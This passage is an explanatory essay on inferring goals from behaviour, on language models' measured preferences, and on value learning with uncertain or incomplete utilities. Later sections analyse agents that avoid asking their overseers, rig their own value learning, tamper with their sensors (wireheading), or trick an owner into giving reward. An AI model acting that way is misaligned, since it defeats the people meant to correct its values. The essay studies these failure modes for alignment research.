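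This matters for a machine that is supposed to help people by working out what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever such a machine does, its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake when judged by some goal it cannot rule out. They compare the problem to Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is". The comparison is loose because what a person wants is itself a fact about her, so the gap here is between facts about what she does and facts about what she wants.

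### Why simplicity does not pick the right goal

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simplicity leads us to the wrong pairs. They measure a pair's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Scientists prefer the simplest theory when many fit the same data, and the same preference might seem to rule out contrived accounts of behaviour, such as an agent that wants to go right and fails nine times in ten.

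One problem is that every sensible pair of goal and planner has a mirror image. On one account, a person wants comfort and company and pursues them imperfectly. On the reversed account, she wants discomfort and loneliness, but her planner avoids whatever the goal favours. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, and the program for the second needs little more than two extra minus signs.

The other problem is that some absurd pairs of planner and goal are about as short as any pair can be. In one, the planner ignores its goal, which is zero everywhere. In another, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate value, and the goal gives 1 to whatever the agent does. Running the planner on the goal in any pair that fits the agent produces the agent's behaviour. A few more lines of code turn that behaviour into either absurd pair, so no pair that fits the agent can be much shorter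 than these two.

The shortest description of a chess program's behaviour probably has to mention winning, because the behaviour is far too varied to list. But the absurd pair can use the same description by putting "look for moves that lead to a win" inside the planner and leaving the goal at zero. The length of the description therefore doesn't determine which parts of it should count as the goal.

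Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones because it must specify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair must specify how much of each price was error. People disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 which answers to Allais's problem were rational, they got different replies, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. The claim that sensible pairs are longer is a conjecture, since proving it would require a formal definition of "sensible". The results about mirror images and absurd pairs also assume an ordinary programming language, because someone could design a language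 in which a single symbol stood for the sensible pair.

Choosing between these accounts requires something beyond behaviour and simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. In the maze, we could assume that agents get what they want more often than not, which rules out the agent that wants to go right. To distinguish the other two accounts, we could look at what is at the end of each arm. If there is food on the left, we can move it to the right. If the agent follows the food, it has no habit of turning left. An observer could still say it has a habit of following food, but the disagreement would then be mostly about whether to call this a habit or a desire.

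We could also use evidence beyond behaviour, such as what the agent says it wants, how it works inside, or how it came about, but each kind of evidence needs its own assumption. For example, training an agent with food as the reward suggests that it wants food only if training tends to instil the goals it rewards, and Levine warns that it often does not. People rely on assumptions like these whenever they judge one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share many of these assumptions because their judgments often agree.

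The assumption that agents do better than chance at getting what they want is hard to give up, just as it is hard to attribute goals to something if those goals never affect what it does. Inferring an agent's values is harder when every account of them makes the agent fairly competent. Someone who takes a second slice of cake and later says she wishes she hadn't may want the cake more than she admits, or may want to eat less and have given in. She does better than chance at getting what she wants on both accounts, so we also need a view about which of her actions count as lapses.

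### Testing a goal description

A description in terms of goals is useful if it predicts better than a description without them. The two descriptions are easiest to tell apart when the surroundings change. Levine uses the example of a thermostat, which we could describe as wanting a warm room. If someone wires its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the thermostat will cool the room further when the temperature drops. Something that wanted warmth and understood the new wiring would stop. The goal predicts the thermostat's behaviour only while the old wiring is in place.

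If we know either an agent's goal or its beliefs, we can sometimes infer the other from its behaviour. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt for the case where the goal is known. Suppose a doctor who wants to cure a patient must choose between two treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one works. As we vary the probability of that factor, she switches treatments at some point, from which we can infer how effective she thinks each treatment is. According to the theorem, if an agent chooses nearly optimally across many such changes, then under certain conditions we can recover an approximate causal model of its surroundings from its choices.

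Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, do the reverse and use beliefs to find goals. They gave language models descriptions of patients and asked how likely each patient was to have a certain illness. In separate prompts, they asked the models to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They then looked for the utilities of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the decisions.

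Suppose these costs are 1, 4 and 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, the expected cost is 1 − p for diagnosing it, 4p for ruling it out, and 0.5 for deferring. A model that minimises expected cost will rule out the illness when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. The consistency score is the percentage of cases in which the model's decision matches the one that minimises expected cost. The same three costs have to explain the model's decisions for every patient, so this description can be wrong, unlike the function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does, which fits any behaviour.

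Yamin and colleagues report that the models were substantially but imperfectly consistent. The fitted costs also helped predict how much a model's decisions would improve if its costs changed. But all the models had trouble stating the costs that best explained their decisions and adopting different costs when told to. A high score does not by itself show that a model weighs costs. A model that diagnosed everybody as ill would score 100% if we set the cost of a false alarm to zero, because diagnosing would then never be worse than the alternatives. We therefore need to compare the model's score with that of the best fixed habit.

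A habit is harder to mistake for a preference when the agent is tested in a different kind of situation. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three language models play three games with a scripted partner. In each round, a model chose a number from 0 to 10. The number was a contribution to a common fund in the first game, a contribution towards averting a shared loss in the second, and the effort put into extracting a shared resource in the third. A habit of choosing high numbers would look generous in the first game and greedy in the third.

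The researchers fitted a utility function with weights on the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them and the effect on the environment. A low contribution might mean that a model put little weight on its partner's payoff or that it failed to plan ahead, so they estimated the weights together with several sources of error, such as planning only one round ahead, repeating the last move and choosing at random. The results from one game helped somewhat to predict behaviour in the others, but preferences estimated from standard economic choice tasks did not consistently predict what the models did in the games.

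Most of the players in this study were told what to care about, so its results are better evidence of how steadily models pursue goals given in a prompt than of goals they already had. Both studies also assume that models tend to choose what they value more. Every method that infers values from behaviour has to settle the problem of the maze by an assumption like this.

### What language models choose

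*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the starting point for most later work on language models' preferences. It used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The researchers showed a model two of these at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which it would prefer. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models this way.

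They then gave each outcome a utility that varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with its own average and spread. If two outcomes have averages one unit apart and a variance of 0.5 each, the model should choose the one with the higher average about 84% of the time. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the fitted function has only two numbers per outcome to account for them all, so it would not fit a model that answered at random.

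The fit improved as models grew larger. Circular preferences like the stamp collector's became rarer. In the largest models, they appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

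Some of the fitted values were disturbing. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve for each country to the utilities of saving different numbers of people there, then found the numbers at which the curves gave equal utility. The model may deny this preference if asked directly. The ratio summarises many separate choices, which could imply it without anyone at OpenAI having decided on it or known about it.

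Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. They also found that a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity could predict the fitted utilities, and more accurately in larger models. This suggests that the utilities correspond to something inside the model, although a model can contain information that doesn't guide what it does.

### Rewording and the pull of the letter A

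The rankings stayed similar when the researchers changed how they asked. They tested GPT-4o and its smaller version in seven languages, with typing errors, with reworded questions, with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" in place of A and B, and after long stretches of unrelated programming material. The utilities correlated strongly across these variations.

The order of the options was more of a problem. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", whichever outcome had that label, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always giving the same letter. They average over the two orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as choosing each outcome half the time. This is a reasonable way to estimate the ranking, but it depends on a decision to treat favouring a letter as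 a habit, like that of the agent that always turns left, and the rest of the behaviour as preference.

Habits of this kind can also affect conclusions about coherence. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models and confirmed that circular preferences become rarer as models become more capable. When models chose between questions to answer, the correlation between capability and circular preferences was −0.67, and it weakened only slightly, to −0.60, without the models that strongly favoured one position. When models chose between tasks from various occupations, leaving out those models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance with only 13 models left. Some of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore be a decline in choosing by position. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models because they consider circular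 choices incoherent whatever causes them. That is fair for judging how well a utility function describes the choices, but less so for inferring what the models want.

Asking for amounts tests consistency more strictly than asking for a choice. If someone would pay $10 for a mug and $6 for a hat, she should want $4 to accept the hat instead of the mug. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked whether language models' estimates of a person's preferences fit together in this way, and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. This suggests that a consistent ranking from one kind of question may not hold for another kind. Because the models were judging somebody else's preferences, the result does not show that their own are inconsistent.

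### From choosing to doing

When a model chooses between two sentences describing outcomes, it faces no consequences and the outcomes never happen. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) tried to get closer to action by comparing models' answers to general questions with their choices in specific scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that the scenarios were still hypothetical.

In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues had models carry out the tasks they chose. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job, models chose the shorter one more often if the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when the tedious and creative jobs required the same amount of text. The researchers also let models write about anything they liked, then composed questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred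 these to questions that people had asked. Neither preference is an obvious product of training, since companies sell these models largely to do tedious work and answer people's questions. But Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and a stable habit would also fit that definition.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94% of further choices on average. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as a competition, in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in some cases and low in others. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome each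 was written for.

The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because telling them plainly how important it was to perform well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. The prize did affect their entries when winning would fund something harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so that result may reflect a general aversion to harm rather than each model's own ranking.

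These models are a little like the mind that could work out that saving the toddler was "fuzzle" and then do nothing about it. They could rank the outcomes consistently, but the ranking had no detectable effect on how well they worked. Models' preferences do affect some of their behaviour, however. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted at a task that earned a donation depended on who would receive the money. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed effects or none on their task performance.

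If a single utility function guided everything a model does, it should show up in the model's effort as well as its answers, and in games as well as questionnaires. The experiments have found only that models' rankings are often stable within one kind of choice and sometimes carry over to another. Nobody had to write these rankings into the models. But a researcher who fits one function to a model's answers still has to show that it describes what the model does when it isn't answering questions.

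## Representing partly defined goals with several utility functions

Anyone who fits a single utility function to an agent assumes that the agent's goals are definite enough for one function to describe, and often they aren't. Someone choosing between medicine and music may be sure that she wants to be useful and to enjoy her work, but not know how much enjoyment she would give up to be more useful. We can represent her with a set of utility functions that all value both usefulness and enjoyment but trade them off at different rates.

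We then need a rule for choosing with several functions at once. If the agent has a definite goal but doesn't know what it is, we can assign a probability to each function and average the utilities using those probabilities. If the goal has gaps, there may be no correct function to assign probabilities to. We can then rank one option above another only when every function does.

### An agent that does not know its own goal

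In his 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey proposed a probabilistic model as an alternative to reinforcement learning, because a program that maximises rewards may find ways of getting them that its designers never intended. The article *value learning*, on the online forum LessWrong, quotes his plan to give the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" instead of a single one. The agent assigns each function a probability based on everything it has done and observed. As *value learners and wireheading* explains, the agent chooses an act by scoring each possible future with these functions, weighted by the probabilities it would assign them if that future came about. The designers must tell the agent what counts as evidence for the right function, but they don't have to know which function that is.

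Nick Bostrom adapted the proposal in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) by adding a value criterion, a fixed standard by which the agent judges which candidate function is the right one. Petersen gives the formula for the value of a possible world w:

Û(w) = U₁(w) × P(U₁ is right | w) + U₂(w) × P(U₂ is right | w) + …

Here P(U₁ is right | w) is the probability that U₁ meets the criterion if the world is as w describes. Each candidate counts in proportion to its own probability.

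In Bostrom's example, someone writes a description of some values, seals it in an envelope, and gives an AI the final goal of realising the values it describes. A utility function meets the criterion if it matches the description. The AI can't read the description, but it can study the person who wrote it and guess what it says. Petersen notes that such a system would have little incentive to harm people in the meantime, since it would think the values in the envelope are fairly likely to forbid this.

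*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists other criteria, including whatever people refer to when they use a certain word, whatever a second AI elsewhere in the universe values, and what a simulated person would report after a great deal of thought. The guide also explains how a value learner differs from a reinforcement learner. Suppose an AI's owner calls some of its actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to want to hear the word as often as possible, and would be willing to trick the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something else it cares about, so a trick would only make the evidence less reliable.

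Petersen reports that Bostrom himself calls the scheme "wildly computationally intractable". A commenter on the reading-group guide also asked why anyone should expect the pool to contain an adequate function. If it doesn't, evidence cannot help, because evidence can only change the probabilities of functions in the pool.

### What it is worth to ask first

An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to find out more before it acts, and in a simple case we can calculate how strong the reason is. Suppose an agent has two candidate functions and two available acts, a and b:

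| | Probability | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 0.6 | 10 | 0 |
| U₂ | 0.4 | 0 | 8 |

If the agent acts now, a has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and b has an expected value of 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so it should do a. But suppose it can first ask someone who knows which function is right. With probability 0.6 it will learn that U₁ is right and do a, which is worth 10. With probability 0.4 it will learn that U₂ is right and do b, which is worth 8. The expected value of asking first is 6 + 3.2 = 9.2. The agent should therefore ask unless asking would itself lower the expected value by more than 3.2.

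A less reliable answer is worth less. If the person answers correctly four times in five, asking first yields 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 8 = 7.36. If the answer is right less than about 65% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the agent would choose action *a* regardless of the answer.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under broad conditions, free information about the world never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. One condition is that the agent's acts don't affect the probabilities of the facts it is unsure about. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a counterpart for an agent that is unclear about its own values. The agent only has to expect that thinking harder about an act might lead it to distinguish versions of the act that differ in value. It doesn't need a list of candidate utility functions.

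For example, suppose someone values an evening out at 5. She suspects that on reflection she would distinguish two kinds of evening, one worth 8 and the other worth 2, though she can't yet say what they are. If she goes out without thinking, she is equally likely to get either kind, so the evening is worth 5 on average. If she thinks first, she can choose the kind worth 8. London and Mohseni prove that the expected gain from reflection is always positive if her present valuation equals the average of the valuations she expects to reach and she thinks it possible that the kinds will differ in value. When each round of reflection takes the same effort and brings less than the round before, she should stop once the effort of the next round would outweigh its expected gain, and she shouldn't start if this is already true of the first round.

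She gains only if she can choose between the versions once she can tell them apart, and people often can't make that choice. The proof also doesn't explain how she came to value one kind of evening at 8. London and Mohseni compare an ordinary agent with an idealised one that has already evaluated every possible distinction. The ordinary agent starts with a coarse part of the idealised agent's utility function, so reflection in this model uncovers existing values, much as opening the envelope would.

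The example with U₁ and U₂ also assumes that a unit of U₁ counts as much as a unit of U₂. If we multiply U₂ by 10, it describes the same preferences as before, because a utility function has no natural unit. But b is now worth 80 if U₂ is right, so its expected value is 32, while a's is still 6. The agent should now do b if it has to act at once. So the functions and their probabilities don't determine what the agent should do until someone has also decided how much a unit of U₁ counts against a unit of U₂.

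No amount of evidence about what the envelope's author prefers, even among gambles, would settle this. We could rescale every function so that its best outcome gets 1 and its worst gets 0, which would make a worth 0.6 and b worth 0.4. But this rule gives equal weight to a function with a great deal at stake and one with hardly anything at stake. Choosing the rule is a value judgment that someone has to make before the agent can start averaging.

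### Whether the agent has one function after all

An agent of this kind seems to learn its values, but we can also describe it as having a single utility function that never changes. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes its rule for choosing in a form that makes this easy to see. The agent picks the act a that maximises

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [ Σ_u u(w) × P(u is right | w) ]

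where e is the evidence so far. The part in square brackets is the formula for Û(w) again. It contains the world w but not the evidence, so the agent could have worked out its value for every world before it learned anything. Evidence affects only P(w | e, a), the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. The rule is therefore ordinary expected utility maximisation with one fixed function.

In the example, a complete description of the world has to include both what the agent does and which function the envelope describes. Doing a is worth 10 if the envelope describes U₁ and 0 if it describes U₂. Doing b is worth 0 if it describes U₁ and 8 if it describes U₂. Learning what is in the envelope makes the agent certain which function it describes, but doesn't change these four utilities. An agent that had always had them, and was unsure only what was in the envelope, would make all the same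 choices. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues for utility functions partly because they can express any complete and transitive preferences among outcomes. An agent that follows the weighted rule has such preferences over worlds, so a single utility function can represent them.

Bostrom accepts the consequence. Petersen quotes him as saying that his value learner "retains an unchanging final goal" and that learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal". On this description, the agent is like the person deciding whether to give her sister penicillin, who changed her plan but not her final end.

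In the model, an agent's values must be given before it can reason about them. The designers have to supply the candidate functions, their relative scales and the criterion, and no evidence can lead the agent to doubt any of these. If a prankster wrote the description in the envelope, the agent could discover this and would still want to do what the description requires.

But the word "given" covers very different cases. An agent with the envelope criterion and an agent whose utility function is U₁ both have a single fixed function. The envelope agent, however, might end up devoting itself to medicine, music or paperclips, depending on what somebody wrote. It must still learn, from evidence, almost all of what we would normally call its values. It is correct to say that its "real" value is to do what is in the envelope, but this tells us little about how it will act.

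The equivalence also holds only for agents that fit the model. The formula requires every complete description of the world to fix the probability that each function is right. That probability need not be 0 or 1, so, as Armstrong points out, an agent could remain uncertain of its values even after collecting all the relevant evidence. But the person choosing between medicine and music may have no rule, even an implicit one, that would turn every possible set of facts into a verdict about what she should value. We could make one up afterwards by recording what she would decide in each case and calling that the right answer, but this would be as empty as the function that gives 1 to whatever an agent does.

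### How an agent can steer its own learning

The envelope is a good criterion in that its contents are already fixed, so nothing the agent does can change which function is right. Other criteria lack this feature, and Armstrong uses a deliberately silly example to show what can go wrong. An agent is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer which it should value. Each cake or death is worth 1 on the corresponding function.

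If the agent doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, with an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will bake a cake when told to value cakes and cause three deaths when told to value deaths, for an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it should ask. But if its designers made it judge future acts by its present mixture of values, baking the cake counts for only 0.5, because the agent is half convinced that cakes matter, and the three deaths count for 1.5. The expected value of asking is then the average of the two, 1, which is less than 1.5, so the agent avoids asking. Armstrong says designers can easily make this mistake without noticing.

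Correcting this error does not solve the whole problem. Suppose the agent works out that the programmer will tell it to value cakes. If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and can cause three deaths, worth 1.5 because each counts for half. It therefore prefers not to ask. If it could instead make three cakes or cause only one death, it would strongly prefer to ask, and would give up some utility to make sure it got the answer.

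The envelope agent would behave differently, because if it foresaw that the envelope would tell it to value cakes, it would already believe that cakes were what mattered and would place no value on three deaths. Armstrong's agent keeps valuing deaths because its designers have, in effect, made cakes valuable only if somebody tells it so. Avoiding the question is correct by the agent's own fixed function, so the mistake is in the criterion. Hibbard calls the general problem an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition.

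As a remedy, Armstrong proposes "conservation of expected ethics", which requires that no act change the agent's expectation of how probable each utility function will be. This resembles the rule that a rational agent can't expect new evidence to make it more confident of something, on average, because it should then already be more confident. The agent can still learn a lot. For example, its confidence in the cake function can go from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, so long as its expectation beforehand was 0.5.

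The rule has a loophole. Suppose the agent can make cakes or deaths, either three of the easy one or one of the hard one, but doesn't yet know which is easy. It expects to make three of whichever is easy, with an expected value of 1.5. If it expects its programmer to say that the hard one is the right thing to value, it expects to make only one, worth 1, so it would rather not hear this. Yet cakes and deaths are still equally likely to be the right thing to value, so the rule has not been broken. To prevent this, Armstrong requires that the rule also hold when any given fact is assumed, such as that cakes are easy. He admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets this condition, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

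Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the problem with an everyday example. A child is choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, and will adopt whichever goal a parent recommends. Rewards come more easily to bankers, so the banker's goal will yield 10 and the doctor's only 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. They show that an agent with a riggable process may even take an action that is certain to be worse by every candidate function, in order to steer the learning in the direction it wants.

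If both parents are sure to give the same answer, but the child doesn't know which, asking either of them only reveals something already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. A process can also be influenceable without being riggable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other. The child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, so the process is not riggable. But if the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the answer, and no earlier fact made one career right.

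Another of their examples shows why this can matter. A coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent gets 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal so that it gets 1 if its side loses. The chance that it will end up wanting white to win is one half either way, so it can't rig the process. It still has good reason to reverse the goal, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

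An agent can also tamper with its evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess program that doesn't know which positions count as wins and learns this from rewards. Without a constraint, it has the same incentive as an ordinary reinforcement learner to alter its sensors so that they always report a win. Everitt and Hutter allow it to consider only acts after which the rewards it expects to observe match those it would expect from its beliefs about the right utility function. Altering its sensors would make it certain of a winning reward when its beliefs about chess don't support that certainty, so the rule excludes the act. They compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Someone who sees milk should change their belief about whether there is any, but deciding to look shouldn't change it, and they shouldn't hold a picture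 of milk in front of their eyes.

Under their rule, designers don't have to list every form of tampering. But the two sets of beliefs must agree whenever the agent hasn't tampered with anything, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to ensure this reliably. Armstrong suggests a cruder remedy for agents whose functions change in other ways. Whenever the agent switches to a new function, its designers add or subtract a constant that exactly cancels what it would gain or lose by the change. The agent then neither seeks nor resists the change. But it also doesn't plan for the change, and will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now.

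These results come from small models, but they explain why we are suspicious of someone who asks for advice only from people who will tell her what she wants to hear. They also show a drawback of treating values as something to learn. In an uninfluenceable process, the right answer never depends on what the agent does, but people don't always think about their lives this way. Someone may go to medical school knowing that it will make her care more about patients, and see this as a reason to go. By the standard of these models, she is interfering with her own learning. She might reply that she is deciding what her values will be rather than trying to find out what they are.

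### When every function has to agree

Giving the functions probabilities makes little sense if there is no fact about which one is right. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes complete preferences, but they had doubts about this assumption. Sauro (2017), in *On the hierarchical nature of partial preferences over lotteries*, quotes them as saying that it may be more realistic to allow that a person can say neither which of two things she prefers nor that they are equally desirable.

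It is easy to confuse these two conditions, because they can lead to the same behaviour. In Sauro's example, a hungry customer has to choose between two dishes she has never heard of. If someone asked whether she liked them equally, she would say that she had no idea. But she would be happy to let a coin decide, just as she would if she did like them equally. A small improvement to one of the options helps to tell the two conditions apart. Suppose A is a job in medicine, A+ is the same job with slightly better pay, and B is a job in music, and that two utility functions represent what the person wants:

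| | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| u₂ | 3 | 4 | 8 |

If one option is better than another only when every utility function ranks it higher, then A+ is better than A, but neither A nor A+ is better or worse than B. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B cannot be equally good, and the person hasn't ranked them.

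Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, states the main later result, which he credits to Shapley and Baucells and to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. If there are finitely many basic outcomes, and an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except perhaps completeness, then a set of utility functions represents those preferences. The agent ranks one gamble at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first gamble at least as high an expected utility as the second. When the preferences are complete, one function is enough. With infinitely many outcomes, such a set may not exist. Sauro adds that several lists of axioms that are equivalent for complete preferences are no longer equivalent without completeness, so theorists must choose among them more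 carefully.

As with a single function, a theorist can construct the set from the agent's preferences, and the agent does not need to have it in mind. The rule also avoids the problem of scale, because it only compares numbers from the same function. If we multiply u₂ by 10, A+ still beats A and nothing else changes.

The rule often fails to identify a single best option. Hibbard objects that preferences must be complete and transitive to support the choice of a most preferred outcome. The objection fails when one option beats all the rest, but it holds in a choice between A+ and B. Sauro thinks that a program acting on someone's behalf can then put off the decision and ask, which traditional decision theory doesn't provide for. In one of his examples, Alice wants help choosing from a huge number of phones. She has preferences about colours, brands and operating systems but doesn't know how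 to trade them off. The program can discard the phones that are worse than others by all her standards and let her choose from the rest.

The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a theory of choice for people with conflicting values. London and Mohseni report that he gives two reasons for such conflicts. The person may not have had time to reconcile her values, or there may be no single correct way to trade one off against another. They add that some moral theories forbid such trades, as when followers of Kant say that a person has a dignity and not a price. Under Levi's theory, the person considers every possible weighting of her values, and any act that is best under at least one weighting is permitted. If this leaves several acts, she can use secondary values to choose between them.

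Levi's test is stricter than excluding an act only when another option beats it on every function. Suppose a third job, C, scores 7 on u₁ and 5 on u₂. Neither A+ nor B beats it on both functions. But if u₁ has more than 20% of the weight, A+ scores higher than C, and if u₁ has less than 60%, B does. At least one of these conditions always holds, so C never scores highest and Levi's procedure excludes it. This seems right, because a coin toss between A+ and B has an expected value of 8 on u₁ and 6 on u₂, which beats C on both.

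Sometimes the person can escape the conflict without weighing one value against the other. London and Mohseni consider someone who values both honesty and compassion and has to choose between telling a painful truth and keeping quiet. If she thinks about different ways of telling it, she may find one that is both more honest and kinder than silence. They prove that there is some chance of this whenever her expectations allow for it, but the chance may be small, and if she finds no such option she still has to choose.

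A person who must choose could also adopt a tie-breaking rule. Danan, writing about how a society should rank options when its members have incomplete preferences, describes a two-stage process that starts with unanimity and falls back on a more decisive rule. One such rule is to judge each option by its lowest score on any function. In the example, A+ gets 4 and B gets 5, so B wins. But if we multiply u₂ by 10, A+ gets 11 and B still gets 5, so A+ wins. Requiring an answer in every case therefore makes the choice depend on the functions' scales again.

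### Trading A+ for A

Some decision theorists argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be exploited. Suppose the agent has A+ and someone offers B in exchange. It doesn't think B is worse, so it may accept. It doesn't think A is worse than B either, so it may then accept an offer of A for B. It now has A, which is worse than A+ on both functions, and whoever arranged the trades has kept the extra pay.

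This resembles the stamp collector's money pump, but her preferences made her want every trade. An agent with incomplete preferences may accept or refuse each one, so the argument shows only that it could lose out.

The agent can protect itself by refusing any option that is worse, on every function, than one it has already given up. Once it has exchanged A+ for B, it will turn down A. It can keep B, or go back to A+ if it gets the chance. It doesn't need to rank A+ against B or compare the scales of the two functions to follow this policy.

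One objection is that the policy makes the agent's choices depend on the past. Consider two agents that both have B, one of which gave up A+ to get it. If someone offers them A, the agent that gave up A+ must refuse and the other may accept, although they face the same options from now on. Those who think a rational agent should consider only the future will find this strange. A defender can answer that the agent should compare whole plans at the start. "Take B, then take A" ends with A, which is worse than keeping A+, so the agent should never adopt that plan. When it later refuses A, it is following the plan it chose. This answer is weaker if the agent couldn't have foreseen the second offer, because it then had no such plan to follow. To refuse A, it would still need to remember A+ and have some reason to care about it.

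An observer who sees an agent with this policy exchange A+ for B and then refuse A could describe it as maximising a single function that gives u₁ 30% of the weight and u₂ 70%. On that function, B is worth 7.1, A+ is worth 6.1 and A is worth 5.1. Any weight on u₁ of up to 40% would fit these choices. But no such weighting guided the agent when it took B. It could equally well have kept A+, and the observer would then have inferred a different weighting. So even if an agent has to avoid a series of trades that leaves it worse off, it doesn't follow that it needs a complete utility function before it starts to choose, because its earlier choices can partly replace one by constraining its later choices.

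### Building one function from partial preferences

Armstrong has also tried to do the opposite, combining a person's incomplete and conflicting preferences into a single utility function that an AI could use on her behalf. He starts from "partial preferences", each of which compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, and is weighted by how strongly she feels about it. He looks for them in the mental models people use to think about such situations, because he and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone can't reveal them. He wants a single function partly because he expects it to be more stable than other kinds of preference in an agent that can modify itself.

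His original method was to turn each partial preference into a small utility function and add them all up. Suppose someone prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and B to E, all with equal strength. For each comparison, we give half a point to the better outcome, take half a point from the worse one, and give zero to every other outcome. A wins twice, so it scores 1. B wins three times and loses once, so it also scores 1. The method makes A and B equal even though she prefers A to B. If she also prefers B to another outcome, F, then B rises to 1.5 and overtakes A only because she has compared B with more outcomes.

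Addition also exaggerates the gaps between outcomes. If she prefers A to B and B to C, the method puts A one point above C. If she then says she prefers A to C, which already follows from the first two preferences, the gap grows to two points. Both faults arise because the method gives zero to any outcome a comparison leaves out, as though she had judged it middling. It treats outcomes she hasn't ranked as if she had ranked them equal, much as an observer might do with Sauro's hungry customer.

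Armstrong's replacement treats each comparison as a target distance between two outcomes. "A over B" sets a target of A being one point above B and has no bearing on C. There may be no set of numbers that meets every target, so the method picks the numbers that minimize the sum of the squared errors. In the example, if we set B at 0, A gets 2/3, C gets −2/3, and D and E both get −1. A is now above B, and will stay there however many other outcomes B beats. The gap between A and C is 4/3, a compromise between the one point from her direct comparison of A and C and the two points from adding "A over B" to "B over C".

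This works only for outcomes connected by a chain of comparisons. If a person prefers A to C and B to D but has made no other comparisons, the method puts A one point above C and B one point above D, but doesn't determine how the pairs relate to each other. Armstrong gives both pairs the same average, which makes A and B equal. An AI using the function would then be as willing to give her A as B, even though she has never said they are equally good.

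Any method for producing a single function has to make decisions like this one, and the person might object to them. Armstrong wants to account for such objections, so he also collects her preferences about how to combine her preferences. But these can conflict too, so he uses the standard method to combine them before letting them alter that method. So some way of combining preferences has to be in place before her views about how to combine them can have any effect.

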